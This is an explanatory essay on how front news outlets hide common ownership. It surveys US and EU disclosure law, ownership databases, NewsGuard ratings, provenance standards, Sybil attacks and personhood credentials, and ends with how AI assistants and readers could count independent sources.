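The United States has had an ownership disclosure rule for newspapers since 1912. A periodical that uses the special postal rate must publish a yearly statement naming its owners and, if it belongs to a company, the main shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1913, partly because cheap postage is a benefit that Congress can attach conditions to. The rule does not cover websites such as the California Courier, because they get no postal discount.

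Company registers often don't show who owns a company. Delaware, for example, registers limited liability companies without asking for their owners' names. Congress tried to address this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. Reporting began in 2024, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report.

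In March 2025 the Treasury abandoned most of the scheme. It announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies, then issued an interim rule exempting them. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still had to report, and they didn't have to name American owners. A federal appeals court upheld the act itself in December 2025, so the exemption was a policy choice that a later administration could reverse.

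Reversing it would be of limited help to readers, because the public and the press never had access to the database and the act exempted tax-exempt organisations. If the Courier belongs to such a nonprofit, even the original law might not have required any disclosure, and any information disclosed would have gone to law enforcement.

Tax returns are more useful because most tax-exempt groups' returns are public. The Markup used them to learn about the Lincoln Media Foundation's growth. But they arrive late. The latest one available in March 2026 covered a year that ended in 2024. Most nonprofits can also remove donors' names from the public copy. A return doesn't have to list every website a nonprofit runs, so it can show that a group is rich without connecting it to the Courier.

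### Foreign agents and paid broadcasts

Foreign sponsors face stricter rules. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, party or company may have to register with the Justice Department. Those who register must report their contracts and payments, which the department publishes, and label the material they distribute. The law exempts American news organisations that are mostly American-owned and have no foreign control or funding.

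The law can uncover hidden funding. In September 2024, prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid well-known American commentators to make videos. According to the indictment, the money came through shell companies and a made-up European banker, and at least some commentators did not know its real source. The commentators seemed independent to their audience, but their pay came from the same source.

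Such cases may become rarer because in February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct similar to traditional espionage, and otherwise to rely on civil enforcement and guidance. Nobody has reported evidence of foreign money behind the California Courier, so there is no basis under the act for asking about its domestic donors.

Under the Communications Act of 1934, a station that is paid to air something must announce who paid, whether the sponsor is foreign or American. Sinclair broadcast more than 1,700 segments for a cancer institute, some styled as news reports, without properly identifying it as the sponsor. The FCC proposed a $13.4 million fine in 2017, and in 2020 Sinclair paid $48 million to settle that case and others.

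Neither the sponsorship rule, which concerns payments from outsiders, nor the ownership caps required Sinclair to tell viewers that its anchors were reading a shared script. The rules also don't cover websites, although a station paid to air a Courier video would have to identify the sponsor.

### News sites in election campaigns

Federal campaign law requires political committees to put a notice on their public websites, which is why the National Republican Congressional Committee's imitation news sites had a box naming the committee. A nonprofit that isn't a political committee has no such general duty for its own site. Since 2023, federal rules have also clearly required notices on many paid online ads, but mainly those that explicitly tell people how to vote or ask for campaign contributions. An article that calls a senator corrupt three days before an election but doesn't mention voting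 usually needs no notice.

Campaign law exempts news stories, commentary and editorials from its spending rules, unless a party, candidate or political committee owns or controls the outlet. Without that exemption, a newspaper that endorsed a candidate in an editorial might have to report the editorial's cost as campaign spending. But the exemption also gives political groups a reason to make their work look like news.

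Both parties can use the press exemption. Courier Newsroom, the Democratic-aligned network, ran eleven local sites in 2024 and concentrated its ad spending on Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Michigan, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Courier Newsroom spent big on a Meta ad blitz in October*. The Federal Election Commission had earlier dismissed a conservative group's complaint against the network, treating Courier as a press organisation. That decision is easier to defend because Courier has reporters. The exemption doesn't depend on whether coverage is balanced, and letting officials judge balance would give them dangerous power over the press.

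Enforcement has been weak even where the law is clear. The commission needs four members to decide cases and lost that quorum in spring 2025, so it could not open investigations or impose penalties.

Much of the California Courier's advertising was about state politics, where state law matters more. One ad described Proposition 50, a 2025 ballot measure on congressional districts, as "a scheme critics say is meant to undermine voter-approved protections". In California, anyone who spends at least $1,000 in a year on messages that unambiguously urge a particular election result generally has to file reports. The Courier could reply that it was only reporting what critics said.

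Meta's own rules don't make up for gaps in disclosure law. A Meta spokesperson told The Markup that sites linked to the Lincoln Media Foundation were not violating the company's policy on inauthentic activity.

### A ban on feigned independence

The American rule closest to a ban on hidden common ownership covers product reviews. Since October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has prohibited a business from falsely presenting a website or organisation it controls as a source of independent reviews or opinions on a group of products that includes its own. A business that knowingly breaks the rule can face a penalty of about $53,000 per violation.

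The FTC pursued this kind of deception before the rule existed. In 2017 it settled a case against two brothers who sold trampolines online. Their ads displayed approval from seemingly independent organizations, including Trampoline Safety of America, which the brothers had made up. A parent comparing trampolines could have mistaken one seller's opinion for agreement among several experts. The new rule makes it easier for the FTC to seek penalties in such cases. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its review rules, although the letters are not findings that the companies broke them.

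The rule prohibits only false claims of independence. It allows a company to review its own products openly and doesn't require it to publish its ownership structure. The rule might also cover a shopping assistant that a retailer secretly ran and advertised as an impartial adviser, because the rule applies to any "entity" as well as to websites.

The FTC's rule has gaps even in commerce. If a public relations firm ran a fake review site for its clients, the rule might not apply because the products would not be the firm's "own", though the FTC could still use its general power against deceptive practices. The rule also does not cover sites that report on politicians. If it did, One Nation would have had trouble describing the Alaska Navigator as "independent news". The California Courier might still have fallen outside the rule, because it seems to have concealed its owner without explicitly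 claiming to have none. A regulator would have to argue that the site's whole appearance implied independence.

Congress would struggle to extend the rule to politics because American courts allow much less regulation of political speech than of misleading advertising. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and appeals courts later rejected Ohio and Minnesota laws against false campaign statements. A law limited to false claims about who owns an outlet would be narrower, and the claims would be easier to check, but a court might still reject it.

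### The case for anonymity

The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that dissenters sometimes need anonymity. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Ohio's elections commission fined her $100 because some of the leaflets did not have her name on them. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the state law 7–2. It described anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority", and reasoned that an author may fear retaliation or may want readers to judge an argument without knowing who made it.

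McIntyre had signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" on the leaflets that omitted her name. She had some help distributing them but wrote them herself, so a reader could have mistaken one woman's argument for a group's. The case therefore protects a mild form of the deception that front outlets use. It is hard to write a law that stops an operator with 27 sites without also restricting someone like McIntyre.

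One option is to require disclosure only above a spending threshold, which could separate McIntyre's few leaflets from the California Courier's $80,000 of advertising. The Supreme Court has been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules when large sums are involved. In *Citizens United* (2010), which allowed unlimited election spending by companies and unions, eight of the nine justices also upheld rules requiring sponsors of certain election ads to identify themselves. According to The Markup, the Lincoln Club had helped to fund the film at the centre of that case. A threshold could miss operators who use AI to run fifty sites for very little money, but it would still apply to those who pay heavily to reach an audience.

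Lawmakers can also exempt people whom disclosure would endanger. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation whose known members had lost jobs and faced violence. The court later excused a small socialist party from naming its donors for similar reasons. However, people may have to identify themselves to an official to ask for the exemption.

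Names given to the government in confidence can still become public. California used to require charities to report their main donors to the state confidentially, but it accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of these reports online. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down the requirement, finding that the state had demanded far more names than it needed.

Governments can also deliberately misuse registers. Russia has used its "foreign agent" register to stigmatise independent journalists and drive away their advertisers. In 2025 Georgia's ruling party passed a similar law that it presented as a copy of the American one. The wording of a disclosure law does not reliably predict its effects where the government chooses which outlets to investigate.

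European publishers see a milder version of the same risk in Article 6. In ENPA's *Press Publishers Warn Against Misuse of EMFA to Justify Press Registries* (2025), newspaper and magazine associations accept that outlets should publish their owners' names, but oppose compulsory registers, which they argue officials could turn into a licensing system. The associations also have a business reason to avoid the paperwork, but their distinction between publishing names and registering is sound. A government can copy published names into a database without making anyone's right to publish depend on being in it.

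Liberties, which also campaigns for press freedom, wants central public registers and praises Slovenia's new law, which requires outlets to submit their owners' details. Without such a duty, officials can only copy what outlets choose to publish, and a front outlet will publish nothing about its owners. A compromise would be to fine outlets that hide or falsify their ownership but never close them for failing to register. Courts rather than ministers would decide disputed cases.

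Outlets can also disclose their owners without naming their writers. Article 6 doesn't require reporters' names, and another article of the same act protects their confidential sources. A Hungarian newspaper could publish an anonymous column by a frightened civil servant and still disclose who owns the paper. An owner who is also the writer can't be separated in this way. The act covers only professional media services, which should exclude many private bloggers, but a lone journalist who makes a living from a newsletter would probably have to be named.

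A rule like the FTC's avoids most of these problems because it lets people stay silent. McIntyre could have left her name off the leaflets, and the Courier could leave its owner's name off its site, as long as neither falsely claimed to be independent. But operators would quickly learn to drop the word "independent" and rely on a local-sounding name, and probably few readers would notice the omission. Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, gave some participants in an experiment a tip sheet for judging news sites, which suggested checking, among other things, whether a site had a credible mission page. The Markup reports that even those participants did not strongly prefer real local news sites to Metric Media's imitations.

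## How could a source's independence be checked?

One solid trace, such as a shared advertising account, can establish that two sources are linked, but no search can rule out a link. The operator may have opened a second account, used a relative's name or given both editors their instructions by phone.

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that two sites have the same hidden operator, and that an investigator would find an existing link 60% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance of a hidden link is

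0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%

If the operator hides the link so carefully that the investigator would find it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden link only to 18%. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of independence when the operator is better at hiding the link.

A more useful check would confirm facts that make independence likely, such as a named owner, separate funding and an editor who can refuse the owner's requests. To pass it, an operator hiding common ownership would have to invent owners and editors or pay people to pose as them. That takes more work or money than staying silent about ownership, and it leaves more evidence for investigators to find. Even so, outlets with different owners, funding and editors can still print the same press release.

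### Ownership databases

Two large projects publish databases of media owners. The Media Ownership Monitor began in Colombia and Cambodia in 2015 and had covered more than 26 countries by 2024. Its researchers prefer official records and ask companies for whatever the records lack, according to the German edition of the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Euromedia Ownership Monitor (EurOMo), which the European Commission helps fund, covers every EU country. EurOMo's *Methodology* (2025) allows only public sources, and researchers leave a field blank if they can't find the answer.

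Besides shareholdings, EurOMo records who finances and manages an outlet and what political or business ties those people have. Its latest edition contains more than 700 outlets, 4,300 people and 2,100 organisations, according to *Who Owns Europe's Media?*, an article by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. EurOMo's search engine displays these entries as a network, so a user can start with one owner and find that person's other outlets.

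Both projects are much better at mapping well-known media groups than finding hidden ones. The Media Ownership Monitor picks at most ten outlets of each type, mainly by audience size, although its German team added 30 regional newspapers and radio stations in 2025. EurOMo's national teams each choose 15 to 30 major outlets and 5 to 10 social media accounts. This is a sensible way to study who influences a country's news, but it leaves out nearly all of the 15,000 French-language AI sites that Jean-Marc Manach counted.

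The databases also have the same gaps as the public records they draw on. For instance, some types of German companies have limited disclosure duties. According to an earlier description of EurOMo's methods, the monitor "cannot claim completeness" because some legal arrangements keep control private. A false owner listed in a company register could also end up in the database.

Ordinary readers see even less, because the public version described in EurOMo's *Search media owners* (2025) omits the names of beneficial owners. Journalists, policymakers and campaigners with a legitimate interest can register for the full version, but someone who only wonders whether two newspapers have the same ultimate owner may be unable to look it up.

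### Standards and ratings

The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, sets a voluntary standard for outlets. The standard, *CWA 17493* (2019), requires an outlet to list all its brand names and web addresses, its beneficial owners and its sources of revenue. Owners must also name any other companies they ultimately own. The standard recommends but does not require protecting journalists from undue influence by the outlet's owners.

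An operator with fifty sites could still get one certified without revealing the rest, because the applicant decides whether the standard covers a single publication or a whole company. The rule about owners' other companies makes this harder, but it doesn't require a list of those companies' websites. If one company ran all fifty sites, there might be no other company to name. An outlet can also withhold details for safety reasons, though it must explain those reasons as fully as it can. This exception protects journalists in danger, but a dishonest outlet could misuse it.

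Under the Journalism Trust Initiative's standard, an outlet first assesses itself and can publish its answers. It may then pay an outside firm to audit them for a certificate that lasts two years. According to the initiative's *FAQ*, an outlet must answer every mandatory question before publishing its report, "regardless of how you answer each of them". A published report is therefore much weaker evidence than a certificate. More than 2,600 outlets use the standard and more than 900 have published reports, but the initiative's announcement of these figures doesn't include how many have passed an audit.

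NewsGuard rates sites whether or not they apply. Its journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria, and disclosing ownership and financing is worth 7.5 points. Under NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site can fail the disclosure criterion if it names its owner only in a copyright notice or terms of service, or if it belongs to a nonprofit and doesn't identify its major donors. The Alaska Navigator would probably fail because its footer is faint and its donors are anonymous.

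But a site that failed only this test would score 92.5, which NewsGuard calls "generally credible". If it also hid its editor and its writers, it would still score 82.5. An undisclosed political agenda could lower its score by another 12.5 points and move it down a category. The scores are meant to measure general reliability, so the written explanation behind each score is a better guide to a site's independence than the score itself.

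Missing ownership details are also common on honest sites. Only 45% of the Pennsylvania news sites in Spotlight PA's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* passed NewsGuard's ownership test, while 99% passed its test for not repeatedly publishing false content. Suppose 5% of sites are front outlets, and the ownership test fails 95% of those and 55% of other sites. A failed test would then raise the chance that a site is a front outlet from 5% to only about 8%.

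Readers have to trust NewsGuard's judgement, and its ratings have become politically disputed in the United States. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* describes an academic audit that found no systematic political bias in which sites NewsGuard misses. Right-leaning American sites did get lower scores, which one researcher attributed to small partisan sites' lack of editorial standards and transparency.

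The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard for an investigation into advertising boycotts, and NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the demand unconstitutional. The commission withdrew the demand in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The case has continued on appeal, where judges have asked what harm NewsGuard suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

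The ratings may have little effect on most readers. In a 2022 experiment, Kevin Aslett, Andrew Guess and colleagues asked randomly chosen Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which showed ratings beside links. On average, the extension had no measurable effect on the quality of the news they read or on their belief in false claims, but people who had been reading the least reliable news did shift towards better sources.

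### Content provenance

A provenance label records where a file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera that follows it computes a short code from the photo, records details such as the time, and adds a digital signature. Editing software can add further signed entries. If someone later changes the photo without recording the change, the photo no longer matches the code. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) note in *Personhood credentials* that a photo from such a camera can carry evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

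Signed records of a picture's origin can help readers count sources. If five sites publish photos of a fire and the records lead back to the same original picture, readers have evidence from one photographer, not five. The same signature on twenty sites would also be good evidence that the sites are linked. But an operator can remove the record or sign each site's pictures under a different company name, so different signatures would be little evidence of who controls the sites. Readers also have to trust the camera maker and whoever checked the signer's name.

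In a 2023 study of 595 people, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues found that provenance labels made people more doubtful of deceptive images and videos. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, it sometimes led people to disbelieve honest ones too.

### One actor with many identities

Hidden common ownership has long been a problem in computer networks. A network may store copies of a file on several strangers' machines in case one fails or cheats, but this protection disappears if one person secretly runs them all. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named this deception and argued that preventing it in a large network is practically impossible without a trusted authority that checks identities.

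Without an authority, strangers can show that they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. Suppose a forum asks each new account to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute. Douceur's proofs imply several ways around such a test:

- An operator with 1,000 times the computing power of a laptop can pass as 1,000 people.
- If the forum tests accounts at different times, one laptop can solve the puzzles one after another and open more than 10,000 accounts in a week.
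- If the forum accepts anyone with three members to vouch for them, an operator with three accounts can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If 300 honest members test newcomers at different times, even an operator with one laptop can show a different identity to each group of three and get 100 accounts.

The third problem also affects news. A site looks more trustworthy when other sites cite it, but one operator can own both the site and those citing it, as with the CopyCop sites.

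Charging a fee for each identity deters an operator only if the fee is high compared with what the operator stands to gain. One Nation spent at least $198,900 advertising its six sites on Meta, which would pay for nearly 20,000 identities at $10 each. A fee high enough to deter One Nation would exclude most of the public.

A central authority that users everywhere trust may be hard to find, and its requests for payment or sensitive information may scare people away, according to *SybilGuard* (2006), which describes a defence that uses real social connections instead. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the authority gives each participant only one identity.

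### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a way to limit how many identities a person can have online without ending anonymity. An issuer, such as a government, would check, perhaps with a passport, that someone is a real person without a credential from that issuer, and then give them a single digital one. When the person joined a website, their phone would prove that they held a valid credential without revealing which one, and give the site a pseudonym.

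The pseudonym would stay the same on that site, so the site could recognise an attempt to open too many accounts. It would differ on every other site, and neither the sites nor the issuer could link the pseudonyms, even if they cooperated.

Adler and colleagues prefer several credential issuers, so that no single one has too much power. If four issuers each gave a person one credential, and a site allowed three accounts per credential, that person could have at most 12 verified accounts and could not run a thousand verified AI personas alone.

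But the operator could hire people. With the same limits, 500 employees could open 6,000 accounts with genuine credentials. The credentials would show that each employee was a person but not who paid them. People might also sell or lend their credentials, or verify accounts and hand them over to bots. Expiry dates and repeat checks would make this more expensive.

The privacy protection would also help an operator who works on several sites. One person could verify an account on a social network, another on a forum and a third as a columnist at a news site, and the credentials would, by design, prevent anyone from linking the three. Within a single service, though, the credentials could show that several AI agents act for the same person without revealing who it is. Adler and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for "undisclosed common principals". For example, it could show that one buyer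 is behind several agents making low offers for the same item.

Users would have to trust the issuers. A dishonest issuer could create fake credentials, so a government that runs covert campaigns could issue them to its own operators. It could also refuse credentials to dissidents. About 850 million people have no official identity document and would be excluded from a system that relied only on such documents. Schroeder and colleagues warn that criminals can hijack verified accounts, but they still consider stronger evidence of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive.

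There is little evidence yet about how well the credentials would work, and the paper's examples of websites using them are hypothetical. World ID, a related system, had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. This is evidence that people will enrol, but not that enrolment reduces deception. The credentials depend on cryptography that attackers can't break, and AI has become much better at finding weaknesses in cryptography since the paper appeared. Two of the paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company behind World ID, although the paper says it doesn't endorse any particular system.

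### Counting owners in an AI answer

When an AI assistant tells a user that several outlets report something, it could count owners and original reports instead of web pages. For example, if it finds six articles accusing a mayor of taking a bribe, it could check how many owners published them and how many original reports they rely on.

| Site | Owner | Basis for the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A | Interview with a contractor |
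| 2 | Company A | Rewrite of site 1's story |
| 3 | Company B | Rewrite of site 1's story |
| 4 | Company B | Court records |
| 5 | Unknown | Rewrite of site 1's story |
| 6 | Unknown | None given |

Two original reports, from two different owners, support the accusation, and a site with an unknown owner repeats it without giving a source. This describes the evidence better than counting the six pages as six sources.

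The assistant needs to count both owners and origins. If site 2 had interviewed a second witness, it would have added new evidence even though Company A owns it. But separately written articles from two colluding sites would appear to have two origins, so the assistant would also need to know who controls the sites.

To count origins, an AI company would need the articles' full text, links and publication times. To count owners, it would need a list that connects each web address to a company and its ultimate owner, with the dates of any sale and an estimate of how certain each connection is. Parts of this list already exist. NewsGuard advertises data on more than 35,000 sources, including their ownership, in its *News Reliability Ratings*, and EurOMo offers a smaller database that software can read. NewsGuard says the publishers it covers account for over 95% of online engagement with news,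 but hidden networks are probably more common among the sites that account for the rest.

Sites with unknown owners are the hardest to count. If the assistant assumes each has a separate owner, it rewards operators for hiding their ownership. If it ignores them all, it will exclude many honest sites, judging by the Pennsylvania figures. A reasonable compromise is to leave these sites out of the count but still use any document or named witness they provide.

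Mistakes in the list could make honest outlets look like fronts, and an AI company could abuse the list by grouping its critics together. The company should therefore show users how it grouped the sites and let outlets challenge the result. Software rather than a model should probably do the counting, because some models respond badly to information about shared origins.

### Naming the company and model behind an assistant

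An assistant could also tell users who runs it and which model produces its answers. Hilton's AI Planner might display the line "Run by Hilton, using a model from Anthropic". Hilton would have to update the line whenever it changed or added a model.

The company that runs an assistant already knows which model it uses, and the model's developer could confirm this from its customer records. Without that information, outsiders would have to identify the model by fingerprinting. A regulator could check the model named on a company's label against the company's bills for AI services, unless the company ran a downloaded model on its own servers.

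Such a label would help people who consult two assistants without realising that both use the same model. It wouldn't show that one person secretly ran both unless it also named the ultimate owner of each company. A model's developer might notice that one customer was paying for several supposedly rival assistants, unless the operator had bought models from different developers.

The label also wouldn't show whether two assistants had the same hidden instructions about a candidate. To check that, an auditor would need each assistant's system prompt and a record of changes to it, because a company can change an assistant's political answers within days, as happened with xAI's Grok.

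### What a reader can check

A reader with a few minutes can do several useful checks:

1. Look for an owner at the bottom of the page, on the "About" page and in the privacy policy.
2. Leave the site and search for its name, together with words such as "owner" or "funding".
3. Look up its Facebook page in Meta's public ad archive to see who has paid for its political ads.
4. Put a distinctive sentence from the article in quotation marks and search for copies.
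5. Follow the story's links back to a document or a named witness, and see whether other outlets rely on the same one.

The first check would have identified One Nation as the owner of the Alaska Navigator, and the fourth would probably have shown that Peach State Post had copied 11Alive's article. Neither would help much with a site that names no owner and publishes AI-written articles. The fifth check also works for a chatbot's answer, because a reader can open two of the pages it cites and see whether both depend on the same report.

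Fairly good evidence supports the second check. In a 2017 study, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford watched professional fact-checkers, historians and students evaluate unfamiliar websites. One was a site about the minimum wage whose parent institute had ties to a public relations firm. The fact-checkers quickly left the site to see what others had written about it, which Wineburg and McGrew call "lateral reading". The historians and students often stayed on the page and judged it by its appearance and its description of itself.

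People can learn this habit. Wineburg and colleagues studied 499 American high school students in a 2022 paper. Students who had six lessons on lateral reading became better at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes. The study tested whether students could judge a source's credibility, which is easier than discovering that two sources share an operator. Shorter training, such as Kevin DeLuca's tip sheet, may achieve less.

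Aslett and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that searching online to evaluate a false news article made people more likely to believe it, by 19% in their first experiment. The effect was strongest among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. An operator with many sites can fill the search results for an obscure claim, so it is probably safer to search first for who runs the outlet.
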